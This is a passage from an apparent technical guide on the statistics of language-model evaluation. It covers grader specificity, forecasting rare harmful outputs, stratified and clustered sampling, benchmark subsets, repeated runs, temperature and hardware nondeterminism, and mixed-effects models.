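So far, the calculation has assumed that the grader notices every failure. Let s be the grader's specificity, the share of truly failing outputs that it marks as failing. A run then produces a recorded failure with probability of at least f × s, so the limit becomes

f = [1 − 0.05^(1/n)] / s

False alarms could only add recorded failures, so the upper limit stays valid if we ignore them. With a specificity of 0.2, meaning the grader catches a fifth of real failures, 300 clean runs give an upper limit of 0.99%/0.2, or about 5%, on the failure rate. The team needs about 1,500 clean runs to bring the limit back to 1%, and about 150,000 to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

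A specificity this low is plausible. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand, and compared its automated checks with a full human review of the conversations. In one batch, the checks caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found, or 22%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the checks flagged none, while reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei put the share caught across batches at about 18%. They call this share "sensitivity" or "recall" because they treat a defect as the positive class; with "pass" as the positive class, it is specificity.

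The judge flagged more than the title suggests, noting a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring sheet had no category for mistakes such as a wrong cart or an ignored confirmation, so it filed nearly all of those under "brand voice". The check that could block a release used only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, not the judge's scores. The 18% and 22% therefore describe the whole automated pipeline, and they count recurring problems rather than individual outputs. The test conversations also included an unusually large share of the types that the checks handled worst. Another team should measure its own grader's specificity rather than borrow 0.2 from this study.

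Zhang and colleagues conclude that an automated failure rate of zero cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. Their argument relies on the standard correction for judge error, which gives an estimate of zero or less when the judge flags nothing. The formula for the upper limit also requires a value for s, the share of true failures the judge catches, and gives no limit when s = 0. An upper limit is still possible if human labels show that s is safely above zero. If the judge catches two of nine failures, the 95% interval for s is 6% to 55%, and an s of 6.3% would raise the limit for 300 clean runs to about 16%.

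### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Running tens of thousands of tests is often too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each item. Besides checking whether a single output is harmful, they can consider the prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, which can be informative even when it is tiny.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random outputs per request, 74% of requests had received at least one harmful answer. Judging errors could produce a similar result, since a judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe output in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests. However, the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for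 Olmo-3-7B, so its false-alarm rate on that model's outputs was at most about 1 in 50,000. False alarms probably explain only a small part of the 74%, unless Llama's refusals are much harder to judge.

Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to avoid drawing 10,000 outputs. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would produce it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. An answer that the original is 1,000 times less likely to write than the altered model therefore counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it works well only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original.

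Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use a small test to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They first measure p, the probability of the behaviour, for each test prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions, among the top scores, the score that one prompt in n exceeds rises linearly with ln n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger n.

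Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts have a p of at least 0.0045% and the top 1 in 1,000 have a p of at least 0.67%. Between these two points, −ln p halves from 10 to 5. If the trend continues on a straight line, −ln p halves again with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast for p is 8% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 29% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one output each could easily have shown no failures.

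The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

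Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful text, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. Angell and colleagues consider relying on such hand-made stand-ins a limitation. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, Jones and colleagues predicted whether the worst prompt would produce useful instructions in more than half its outputs, and they were right 75% of the time.

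The extrapolation also assumes that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve. If a rare type of prompt behaves differently but doesn't appear among the 900, the line contains no information about it. The researchers checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but a popular model receives billions of requests a day.

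## How does the choice of questions affect the result?

Suppose a company's support assistant passes 95% of routine requests and 60% of hard ones. A test with equal numbers of each has an expected pass rate of 77.5%. If 90% of the company's real traffic is routine, the expected pass rate in use is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%, or 91.5%. A larger test with the same even split would estimate the 77.5% more precisely but would not close the 14-point gap.

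The mix of items can also change which system looks better. A rival assistant that passes 92% of routine requests and 75% of hard ones scores 83.5% on the even test, six points ahead of the first assistant. On the company's traffic it scores 90.3%, slightly behind the first assistant.

### Population, frame and selection

The *target population* is everything that a claim covers, such as all the requests that customers will send next year. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the team can draw items, such as last month's logs. The two rarely match. Last month's logs contain no questions about a product the company has yet to launch, so no sample from those logs can include any.

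The team also needs a rule for selecting items from the frame. In a *simple random sample*, every item has the same chance of selection. In a *stratified sample*, the team sorts the frame into groups called strata, such as routine and hard requests, and draws items at random from each. In a *cluster sample*, it draws whole groups at random, such as all the questions about one passage of text. A *convenience sample* is whatever items are easy to get. The chances of selection are known for the first three kinds of sample but not for a convenience sample. Knowing them lets the team calculate a standard error and correct for any group that it sampled too heavily.

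In the best available count, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that 12.3% of the benchmarks it reviewed relied on convenience sampling alone and another 27.0% used it in part. (The 27% cited in *EvalSafetyGap* leaves out the first figure.) The total is lower than the common description of most benchmarks as convenience samples suggests. More often, benchmark developers deliberately chose items to cover a range of tasks, or filtered a larger set by some rule. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling. For the rest, a claim about real use needs a separate argument that the items resemble that use. These shares are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately.

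That argument can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, which bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers. In the blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that a score of 90% on a benchmark rarely means a model will succeed on 90% of tasks of that kind, partly because benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check automatically.

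A law firm that wants to know how a model would do on the firm's work could draw 100 of its own questions at random. If the model passed 90 of them, the standard error would be 3 percentage points. That is much larger than on a big public test, but the choice of questions would not bias the result.

### Stratified estimates

If the team knows what share of the target population each stratum makes up, it can test the strata in any proportions and weight the results afterwards. Let W be a stratum's share of the population, r its observed pass rate, θ its true pass rate and n the number of items drawn from it. Then

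Stratified estimate = sum over strata of W × r

Variance = sum over strata of W² × θ(1 − θ) / n

The weights appear squared in the variance because multiplying an estimate by W multiplies its variance by W².

Suppose the company tests 200 routine and 200 hard requests, and the assistant passes 190 and 120 of them. The raw pass rate is 310/400, or 77.5%, and the weighted estimate is 91.5%. Its variance is 0.81 × 0.0475/200 + 0.01 × 0.24/200 = 0.000204, so the standard error is 1.4 points. Other ways of dividing the 400 items give different precision:

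| Design with 400 items | Standard error, all traffic | Standard error, hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of traffic | 1.39 points | about 7.7 points |
| 200 routine, 200 hard | 1.43 points | 3.5 points |
| 360 routine, 40 hard | 1.29 points | 7.7 points |
| 320 routine, 80 hard | 1.23 points | 5.5 points |

A simple random sample would contain 40 hard requests on average, but it could easily contain 30 or 50, which would shift the measured pass rate. Fixing the number at 40 removes this source of error. The 320/80 split gives the most precise estimate for overall traffic because it follows Neyman allocation, which sets each stratum's sample size in proportion to W × √(θ(1 − θ)). Hard requests get more than their 10% share because their results are less predictable. The even split is the least precise of the four for overall traffic but the most precise for hard requests,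 so a team mainly concerned with them may prefer it.

The weighted estimate depends on the assumed share of hard requests. If 20% of requests are hard instead of 10%, the expected pass rate is 88%, not 91.5%. The standard error does not account for this uncertainty in the weights.

Stratification helps most when pass rates differ between strata, and they may differ little between strata that seem like obvious choices. Keller and colleagues estimated how difficult each question in the science test GPQA-Diamond was for 22 models. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Stratifying that test by subject would probably work better than stratifying it by the writers' labels.

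### When suspicious outputs get more review

Teams that monitor a system in use often send a larger share of suspicious outputs than of ordinary ones to human reviewers. This finds more failures per hour of review, but it makes the raw failure rate among reviewed outputs far higher than the rate among all outputs.

Suppose an assistant produces 10,000 outputs in a week and a filter flags 500 of them. Reviewers read a random half of the flagged outputs and a random 2% of the rest:

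| | Outputs | Chance of review | Reviewed | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 0.5 | 250 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 0.02 | 190 | 4 | 50 | 200 |

The reviewers found 104 failures in 440 outputs, or 23.6%. To estimate the rate for all 10,000 outputs, the team gives each reviewed output a weight of 1/π, where π is its chance of review:

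Estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum over reviewed failures of 1/π

This gives 400/10,000, or 4.0%. The method is unbiased because a failure with a 2% chance of review counts as 50 failures when reviewers read it and as none when they don't, which averages to one.

Half of the estimated failures come from just four reviewed outputs. The Wilson interval for the unflagged failure rate runs from 0.8% to 5.3%, so the filter may have missed between about 80 and 500 failures. Reviewers can narrow that range by reading more unflagged outputs. If they read only flagged outputs, π is zero for the rest and no weight can correct the estimate.

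Evaluators use the same idea to save money on tests. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, describes methods that sample informative items more often and then correct the score with inverse-probability weights. In other methods, a cheap judge scores every output and people check a small subset, sometimes focusing on outputs the judge probably got wrong.

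### Items kept because earlier models failed them

To keep a benchmark difficult, some authors discard the items that existing models pass. Ling and colleagues note that such benchmarks report the score on the remaining items and do not reconstruct the score on the original set. The reported score describes only hard items, and it is biased against the models used for filtering.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which model A always passes 700, never passes 100 and passes the other 200 half the time. In one run, A fails the 100 it never passes and about 100 of the other 200. If a filtered test keeps only these 200 or so failed items and reuses A's recorded results, A scores 0%, but on a fresh run it would score about 25%. Suppose model B also passes 80% of the original items, but its failures are unrelated to A's. B would score about 80% on the filtered test, although the two models are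 equally good on the full set. Real models tend to fail many of the same items, so the bias against A is usually smaller than this.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists independence between the test set and the test-takers among the statistical conditions for a valid test. Filtering by past failures violates that condition. Weighting the remaining items can't correct this, because the items that A passed had no chance of selection. But if the benchmark's developers also kept a random 80 of the 800 items that A passed and gave each a weight of 10, they could still estimate scores on the original 1,000.

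### Items that come in clusters

The coin-toss formula for the standard error assumes independent items. Reading tests break this assumption because they include several questions per passage, and a model that misinterprets a passage may get most of the questions about it wrong. The same problem arises when a team rewords each item several times or uses a model to generate variations on it.

Suppose a test has k clusters of m items each, so n = km. Each mark has variance σ² = θ(1 − θ), and any two marks from the same cluster have correlation ρ. The total number of passes in one cluster has m variance terms and m(m − 1) terms for pairs of different items, each equal to ρσ²:

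Variance of a cluster's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the clusters are independent, adding up all k of them and dividing by n² gives

Variance of the pass rate = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a simple random sample. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*. With 100 passages, five questions on each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 500 questions give about as much precision as 227 independent ones. The effective sample size would be 500 if ρ were 0 and 100 if ρ were 1, because every question on a passage would then have the same result.

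Real clusters often differ in size, and nobody knows ρ beforehand. Miller therefore recommends estimating the error directly from the marks. Let Y be an item's mark and r the overall pass rate. In each cluster, add up the differences Y − r and square the total. Then

Clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum of the squared cluster totals)

Suppose a test has four passages with five questions each, and a model passes 5, 5, 4 and 2 of the questions on them. The overall pass rate is 80%, an average of 4 per passage, so the cluster totals, measured as differences from 4, are 1, 1, 0 and −2. Their squares add up to 6, and the clustered standard error is √6/20, or 12.2 points. The ordinary formula gives 8.9 points.

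Miller calculated both errors for real results from Anthropic models. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each. The square of the ratio between the two errors is the design effect:

| Test | Items | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
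| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many items as RACE-H but only about a third of the effective sample size. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading tests in the Llama 3 technical report are probably too narrow.

Adding more items to the same clusters helps less and less. With k clusters of m items each, the effective sample size approaches k/ρ as m grows, where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. MGSM's design effect implies a ρ of about 0.28, so translating its 250 problems into more languages could never raise the effective sample size above about 890. Writing new problems would help more, because each one adds a cluster.

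The clustered error applies to claims about new problems or passages. For a score on the fixed items alone, only the randomness of the outputs matters. For a claim about languages outside MGSM, the ten languages are a small sample, and clustering by problem does not account for that.

### Clustered errors on small tests

The clustered formula has the same weaknesses as the Wald interval. In the four-passage example, its 95% interval runs from 56% to 104%. It also estimates the variation between passages from only four totals.

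Bowyer and colleagues checked the formula on simulated tests of 3 to 100 items. They drew an overall pass rate θ for each test, then drew each cluster's pass rate from the distribution Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)). The clusters differ widely when d is small, and the correlation within a cluster is ρ = 1/(1 + d). On small tests, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals contained θ less often than they should have. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave intervals that contained θ as often as they should at every test size.

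That method draws 10,000 random pairs of θ and d from the prior. It weights each pair by the probability that it would produce the observed number of passes in every cluster, redraws pairs in proportion to those weights, and takes the middle 95% of the redrawn θ values. Bowyer and colleagues provide short Python code for it and say they know of no ready-made frequentist alternative.

The Bayesian method again had an advantage because its prior matched the distributions used to generate the data, as in the simulation of independent items. Coverage stayed close to ideal when Bowyer and colleagues changed how they chose θ, but the checks they describe did not vary the distribution of d. Their distribution of d also implies strong clustering, with a median ρ of about 0.59. Miller's ratios imply values of roughly 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H, if we treat the clusters as equal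 in size. The clustered formula may therefore do somewhat better on many real tests than in the simulation. It is a reasonable choice with hundreds of clusters, but with ten passages the Bayesian interval is safer, however many questions each passage has.

### When a random subset is enough

Running a large benchmark in full can be expensive, so teams often run only part of it. If a team draws n of a benchmark's N items at random, the standard error of the subset's score as an estimate of the full score is approximately

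√[θ(1 − θ)/n × (1 − n/N)]

The second factor shrinks the error as the subset approaches the full set. For a model that passes 80% of a 10,000-item benchmark, a random subset of 1,000 items gives an error of 1.2 points, and one of 100 items gives 4.0 points. A thousand items are enough to detect a ten-point drop after an update, but not to distinguish 80% from 81%. Miller suggests choosing the subset size based on the smallest difference the team needs to detect.

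A subset large enough to estimate the overall score can still be too small to estimate the score in each category. If the benchmark has 20 equal categories, a random sample of 1,000 items includes about 50 from each, and the standard error for a category with an 80% pass rate is 5.7 percentage points.

Clusters affect how the team should draw the subset. If the team can run only 250 MGSM items, running one language version of every problem gives much more information about overall performance than running all ten versions of 25 problems, which would be equivalent to only about 70 independent items. But one version per problem gives no information about the correlation between versions. Miller recommends drawing whole clusters to estimate the variance.

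### Choosing a small subset

Since 2024, many researchers have tried to improve on random sampling by choosing items that represent the whole benchmark. Some methods group items by how earlier models performed on them and run one or a few from each group. Others use only the items' content. *Less is more* (2026) cut a telecommunications test to 10% of its size without using any past results. The ranking of models on the smaller test had a correlation of 0.98 with the original ranking, and accuracy changed by less than 2% on average. *Scales++* (2025) used 0.25% of the items behind the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, and predicted full scores with a mean absolute error of 3.2%. If that means percentage points, a random sample of 100 items would have about the same average error at a pass rate of 80%. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's score on a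 whole benchmark from its scores on other benchmarks.

Careful selection may matter less than these results suggest. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. Each method could use the full results of three-quarters of the models, but had to estimate the scores of the rest from only 50 items. One of the best methods drew the 50 items at random and predicted the full score with a regression fitted to the models with full results. Its average error was 37% lower than that of the plain average of the 50 marks, about the same reduction as increasing the sample to 125 items would give. Searching through 10,000 random subsets for the best one raised the reduction only to 42%.

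But an average can hide occasional bad subsets. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) finds that random subsets usually work well but sometimes produce large errors, mainly because models tend to pass and fail the same items. An unusually easy subset therefore inflates all their scores at once. The paper proposes drawing several random subsets and using a few models to pick the best, which makes large errors less common.

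All these savings are harder to obtain for new models. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used results from weaker models to predict the scores of the strongest, and most methods no longer beat the plain average of a random sample. The regression was fitted to the relationship between results on 50 items and full scores among weaker models, which may not hold for a model that solves problems none of them could. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* also reports that fixed subsets chosen from earlier models' results do not generalize well, and proposes choosing a different subset for each model. Selecting items by content, as *Scales++* does, avoids assuming that new models will fail where old ones did, but Ling and colleagues warn that items with very different wording may still test the same ability.

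One method in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues did consistently beat the plain average for stronger models, though usually by a modest amount. It uses the older models' results to check whether the random sample was unusually easy or hard:

Estimate = sample pass rate + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for untested items − average prediction for tested items)

A regression predicts the new model's mark on each item from the older models' marks on it. Suppose a new model passes 40 of 50 items from a 1,000-item benchmark, and the average predictions are 82% for the tested items and 78% for the others. The tested items were probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate for the whole benchmark falls from 80% to 76.2%. If the older models' results don't help predict the new model's, the two averages will be close together and the estimate will stay near 80%.

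A carefully chosen subset therefore works best for routine checks on models that resemble earlier ones. If a model may be much stronger than its predecessors, a random sample is safer, with this correction applied if older results are available.

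## How many times should each question be run?

A team with 100 questions and a limit of 400 runs could run each question four times, or write 300 more questions and run all 400 once. The better choice depends on how much scores vary between questions and between runs of the same question, and on whether the team is making a claim about only the original 100 questions or also about others like them.

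### Variation between items and between runs

Write x for an item's pass probability (pᵢ in the earlier formulas) and σ² for the variance of its mark from run to run, x(1 − x). If the team runs each of n items K times and averages all the marks, the variance for generalized accuracy, as Miller derives it, is

[Var(x) + E[σ²]/K] / n

Var(x) measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this system, and rerunning the same items does not reduce it. E[σ²], the average of σ² over the items, measures how much the system's score on a single item varies between runs, and averaging K independent runs divides it by K.

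For benchmark accuracy, only the second term counts. The variance is E[σ²]/(nK), which more repeats can make as small as the team can afford.

In Miller's worked example, difficulty is evenly spread, so x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The mean of x is 1/2 and the mean of x² is 1/3. Var(x) is therefore 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and E[σ²] is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. For 100 items, the standard errors in percentage points are:

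| Runs per item | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 2.9 | 0 |

Going from one run to four cuts the error for generalized accuracy by 1.5 points, but going from four to ten cuts it by less than half a point. Miller advises raising K until E[σ²]/K is small compared with Var(x).

Some tests need no repeats. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct one as the score. This equals the average score over infinitely many runs. The method doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering, because the answer then depends on the reasoning, which can differ from run to run.

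### New items or more repeats?

With a fixed total of B = nK runs, the variance for generalized accuracy is [K × Var(x) + E[σ²]]/B, which is smallest when each item is run once (K = 1). In the example, running 400 items once each gives a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 points for running 100 items four times each.

That comparison assumes that new items are free. If writing and checking an item costs c and a run costs r, the most precise design for a given amount of money has

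K = √[(c/r) × E[σ²]/Var(x)]

When difficulty is evenly spread, E[σ²]/Var(x) is 2. With that ratio, if an item costs 50 times as much as a run, the team should run each item about ten times. New items must also be independent of the old ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that all the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, come from 12 code repositories, so a team choosing 40 tasks must also choose how many repositories to draw them from.

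*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of spending a budget on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Running every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of adding questions first and then varying the wording of the prompt. A third plan, which ran each question once, stopped improving once it had used all the questions.

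The target in that experiment was the score on a fixed set, so the item term disappears when every item is used. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance when a team runs only M of a benchmark's N items. The item term is multiplied by 1 − M/N, as in the earlier formula for random subsets, and the run term is added to it.

When only benchmark accuracy matters, the team can give some items more runs than others. An item that the system always passes contributes no run noise, so repeating it doesn't make the estimate more precise. The ideal number of runs for each item is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of its score across runs. This is Neyman allocation with every item as its own stratum. If difficulty is evenly spread, it lowers the variance from run noise by only about 7%. If the system is perfectly consistent on 80% of the items and passes the rest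 half the time, it lowers that variance by 80%.

But nobody knows σ beforehand. A team could estimate it from a pilot with two runs per item, but an item with a true pass probability of 0.9 gives the same verdict twice 82% of the time. It would usually look consistent and get no more runs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that allocating runs based on a small pilot can be less efficient than running every item the same number of times. Equal repeats are safer unless the pilot is fairly large.

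### Repeats are not new items

Four runs on each of 100 items produce 400 marks, and it is tempting to put n = 400 into the coin-toss formula. In the example, that gives a standard error of 2.5 points for generalized accuracy when the right figure is 3.5. The four marks on an item are a cluster, and the correlation within it is

ρ = Var(x) / [Var(x) + E[σ²]]

Here ρ is 1/3, so the design effect is 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2, and the 400 marks are equivalent to 200 independent ones. Real systems can be much more consistent. In the five-run programming test by Zhou and colleagues, pooling roughly halved the interval for new problems, which implies a ρ of about 0.8.

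You can avoid the mistake by averaging the K marks on each item before calculating the standard error, which is then the standard deviation of the n item averages divided by √n. This way, repeats of the same item don't count as extra items.

For benchmark accuracy, many teams run the whole test several times and take the standard deviation of the total scores. Wang shows that this wastes information. In a simulated test with 100 items, five runs and a pass probability of 0.5 for every item, the variance estimated from the five totals was typically off by about 70%. Estimating the variance separately for each item and averaging the 100 estimates reduced the typical error to about 3%. This second method assumes that results on different items are independent within a run, which would be false if, for example, a slow server spoiled one whole run.

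### Why temperature zero is no cure

*Temperature* controls how randomly the model picks the next token. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so in principle every run gives the same answer and E[σ²] is zero. Evaluators often use this setting to remove noise.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove variation between runs, with the example of a true-or-false test where the model answers in one token. At temperature 1, the model's chance of passing an item, x, is evenly spread from 0 to 1 across items. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it passes every item with x above 0.5 and fails every item below. This removes the variation between runs but raises Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4. With 100 items, a single run has a standard error of 5.0 points at either temperature. Repeats could bring it down towards 2.9 points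 at temperature 1 but have no effect at temperature 0, so the smallest possible variance is three times as large at temperature 0.

Lowering the temperature to 0 can also change the expected score. If x is instead evenly spread from 1/3 to 1, the expected score rises from 67% at temperature 1 to 75% at temperature 0.

Both effects appear in real results. Wang measured the noise in score differences between models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of it came from variation between items at temperature 0.2 and from variation between runs at 0.8, but the total was about the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested DeepSWE-preview, a programming model, on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. With a simple set of tools, the model solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2,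 scored about the same at 0 as at its usual temperature. Evaluators should therefore use the temperature that people will use in practice, and reduce noise by running each question more times.

### Randomness from hardware and environments

Runs at temperature 0 can still differ. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ too.

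Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued that identical requests get different outputs mainly because the load on the server changes, which changes the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) and Willison (2025) both credit them with this explanation. An older explanation was that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. When the researchers sent one large model the same request 1,000 times, they got 80 different outputs, which matched for the first 102 tokens, according to msuiche in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*.

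The effect on scores depends on the size of the test. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models under different hardware settings. With a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of accuracy reached 8.4 points on the 2024 AIME, which has few problems, but was only 0.2 to 1.6 points on MATH500, which has 500.

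Small differences between runs can grow more in agent tasks, which take many steps. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of one model on the same bug at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run planned to "search for" a piece of code, and the other planned to "check" the source code. The first run searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

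An agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on, since a task can fail because memory or time ran out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that settings such as these limits can move scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. Repeating the runs with the same settings doesn't average this out, because the settings shift the whole set of runs up or down together. The developers of Terminal-Bench, a test of work on the command line, ran its tasks with plenty of spare resources to find limits that would not affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0.

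### Measurements of run-to-run noise

In one of the largest experiments on this question, Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models with two *scaffolds* (the software that lets a model use tools) and tested each pair at two temperatures. They ran every combination ten times on the 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

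They also write that the noise never fell at temperature 0 and sometimes rose, for instance from 0.7 to 1.2 points. That rise could be chance, because a standard deviation based on ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. The evidence that noise persists at temperature 0 is much stronger than the evidence that it rises.

One of the combinations solved 34.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The coin-toss formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run at that pass rate, so about half of the variance comes from the runs and half from the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error for these 500 tasks from 1.5 points to 0.5, but for new tasks of the same kind only from 2.1 to 1.6. The 1.6 figure is optimistic because it treats tasks from the same repository as independent.

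An average score can stay steady across runs even when results on individual tasks change. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of an early programming agent scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, although the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a test of one agent five times and got a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet on 16 of 32 scenarios the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. Independent changes like these largely cancel out in an average, but they still affect a user who has one particular task.

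Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked AI agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. They ran each of six agent–model pairings 52 times and scored the results on a million flights that the agents never saw. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Its typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095 on average. Scoring error was about 0.0005, so nearly all of the variation between runs came from the agents and the servers behind them. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. These numbers come from a single task with small differences between agents, so they shouldn't be applied to other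 tasks.

Wang's measurements are broader, covering more than 100,000 pairs of models. They compare two models on the same items, so the difficulty the models share cancels out, which removes much of the item variation and leaves mostly run noise. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the item part of the standard error was typically less than half of the run part. The 80% share for items on MMLU came from the scores of single models, so the two results are consistent. Repeats therefore help more in comparing two models than in estimating one model's score. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis doesn't correct for clusters.

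### NIST's mixed models

Averaging the marks on each item makes few assumptions. Keller and colleagues propose *generalized linear mixed models*, which assume more and give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. A simple model of this type for pass/fail marks is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β + u, with u ~ Normal(0, τ²)

where p is the probability that a system passes an item, β is the system's ability and u is how easy the item is. The left-hand side, the *log-odds*, can take any value, so p always stays between 0 and 1. The model is "mixed" because β is a fixed number for each system, while the u values are treated as random draws from a population of items.

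Suppose a system has β = 1.5 and the items have τ = 2. It passes an item of average difficulty 82% of the time and an item with u = −2 only 38% of the time. Generalized accuracy, the average of p over the bell curve of u, is 71.5%. It is lower than 82% because a hard item lowers p more than an equally unusual easy item raises it.

Keller and colleagues tested the approach in simulations and on 22 models, with three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). In the GPQA-Diamond results that NIST shows, the simple average gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy, averaging several runs per item gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. The accuracy estimates were similar.

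The model also estimates u for every item. An item that is far harder than the rest may have a wrong answer key, so these estimates show which items to check first.

Two tasks with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between questions and between runs of the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table task varied more between questions but less between runs of the same question than results on the logic task. A team with a limited budget should therefore add questions to the table task, while repeated runs would help more on the logic task.

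The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. The simple model above assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale, and that an item that is hard for one system is equally hard for the others. If a few items are nearly impossible and the rest are easy, the bell curve fits badly and the interval may be wrong. NIST says the models are accurate when well specified and offer some ways to check the assumptions. A cautious evaluator could also report the simpler interval and investigate any disagreement between the two.

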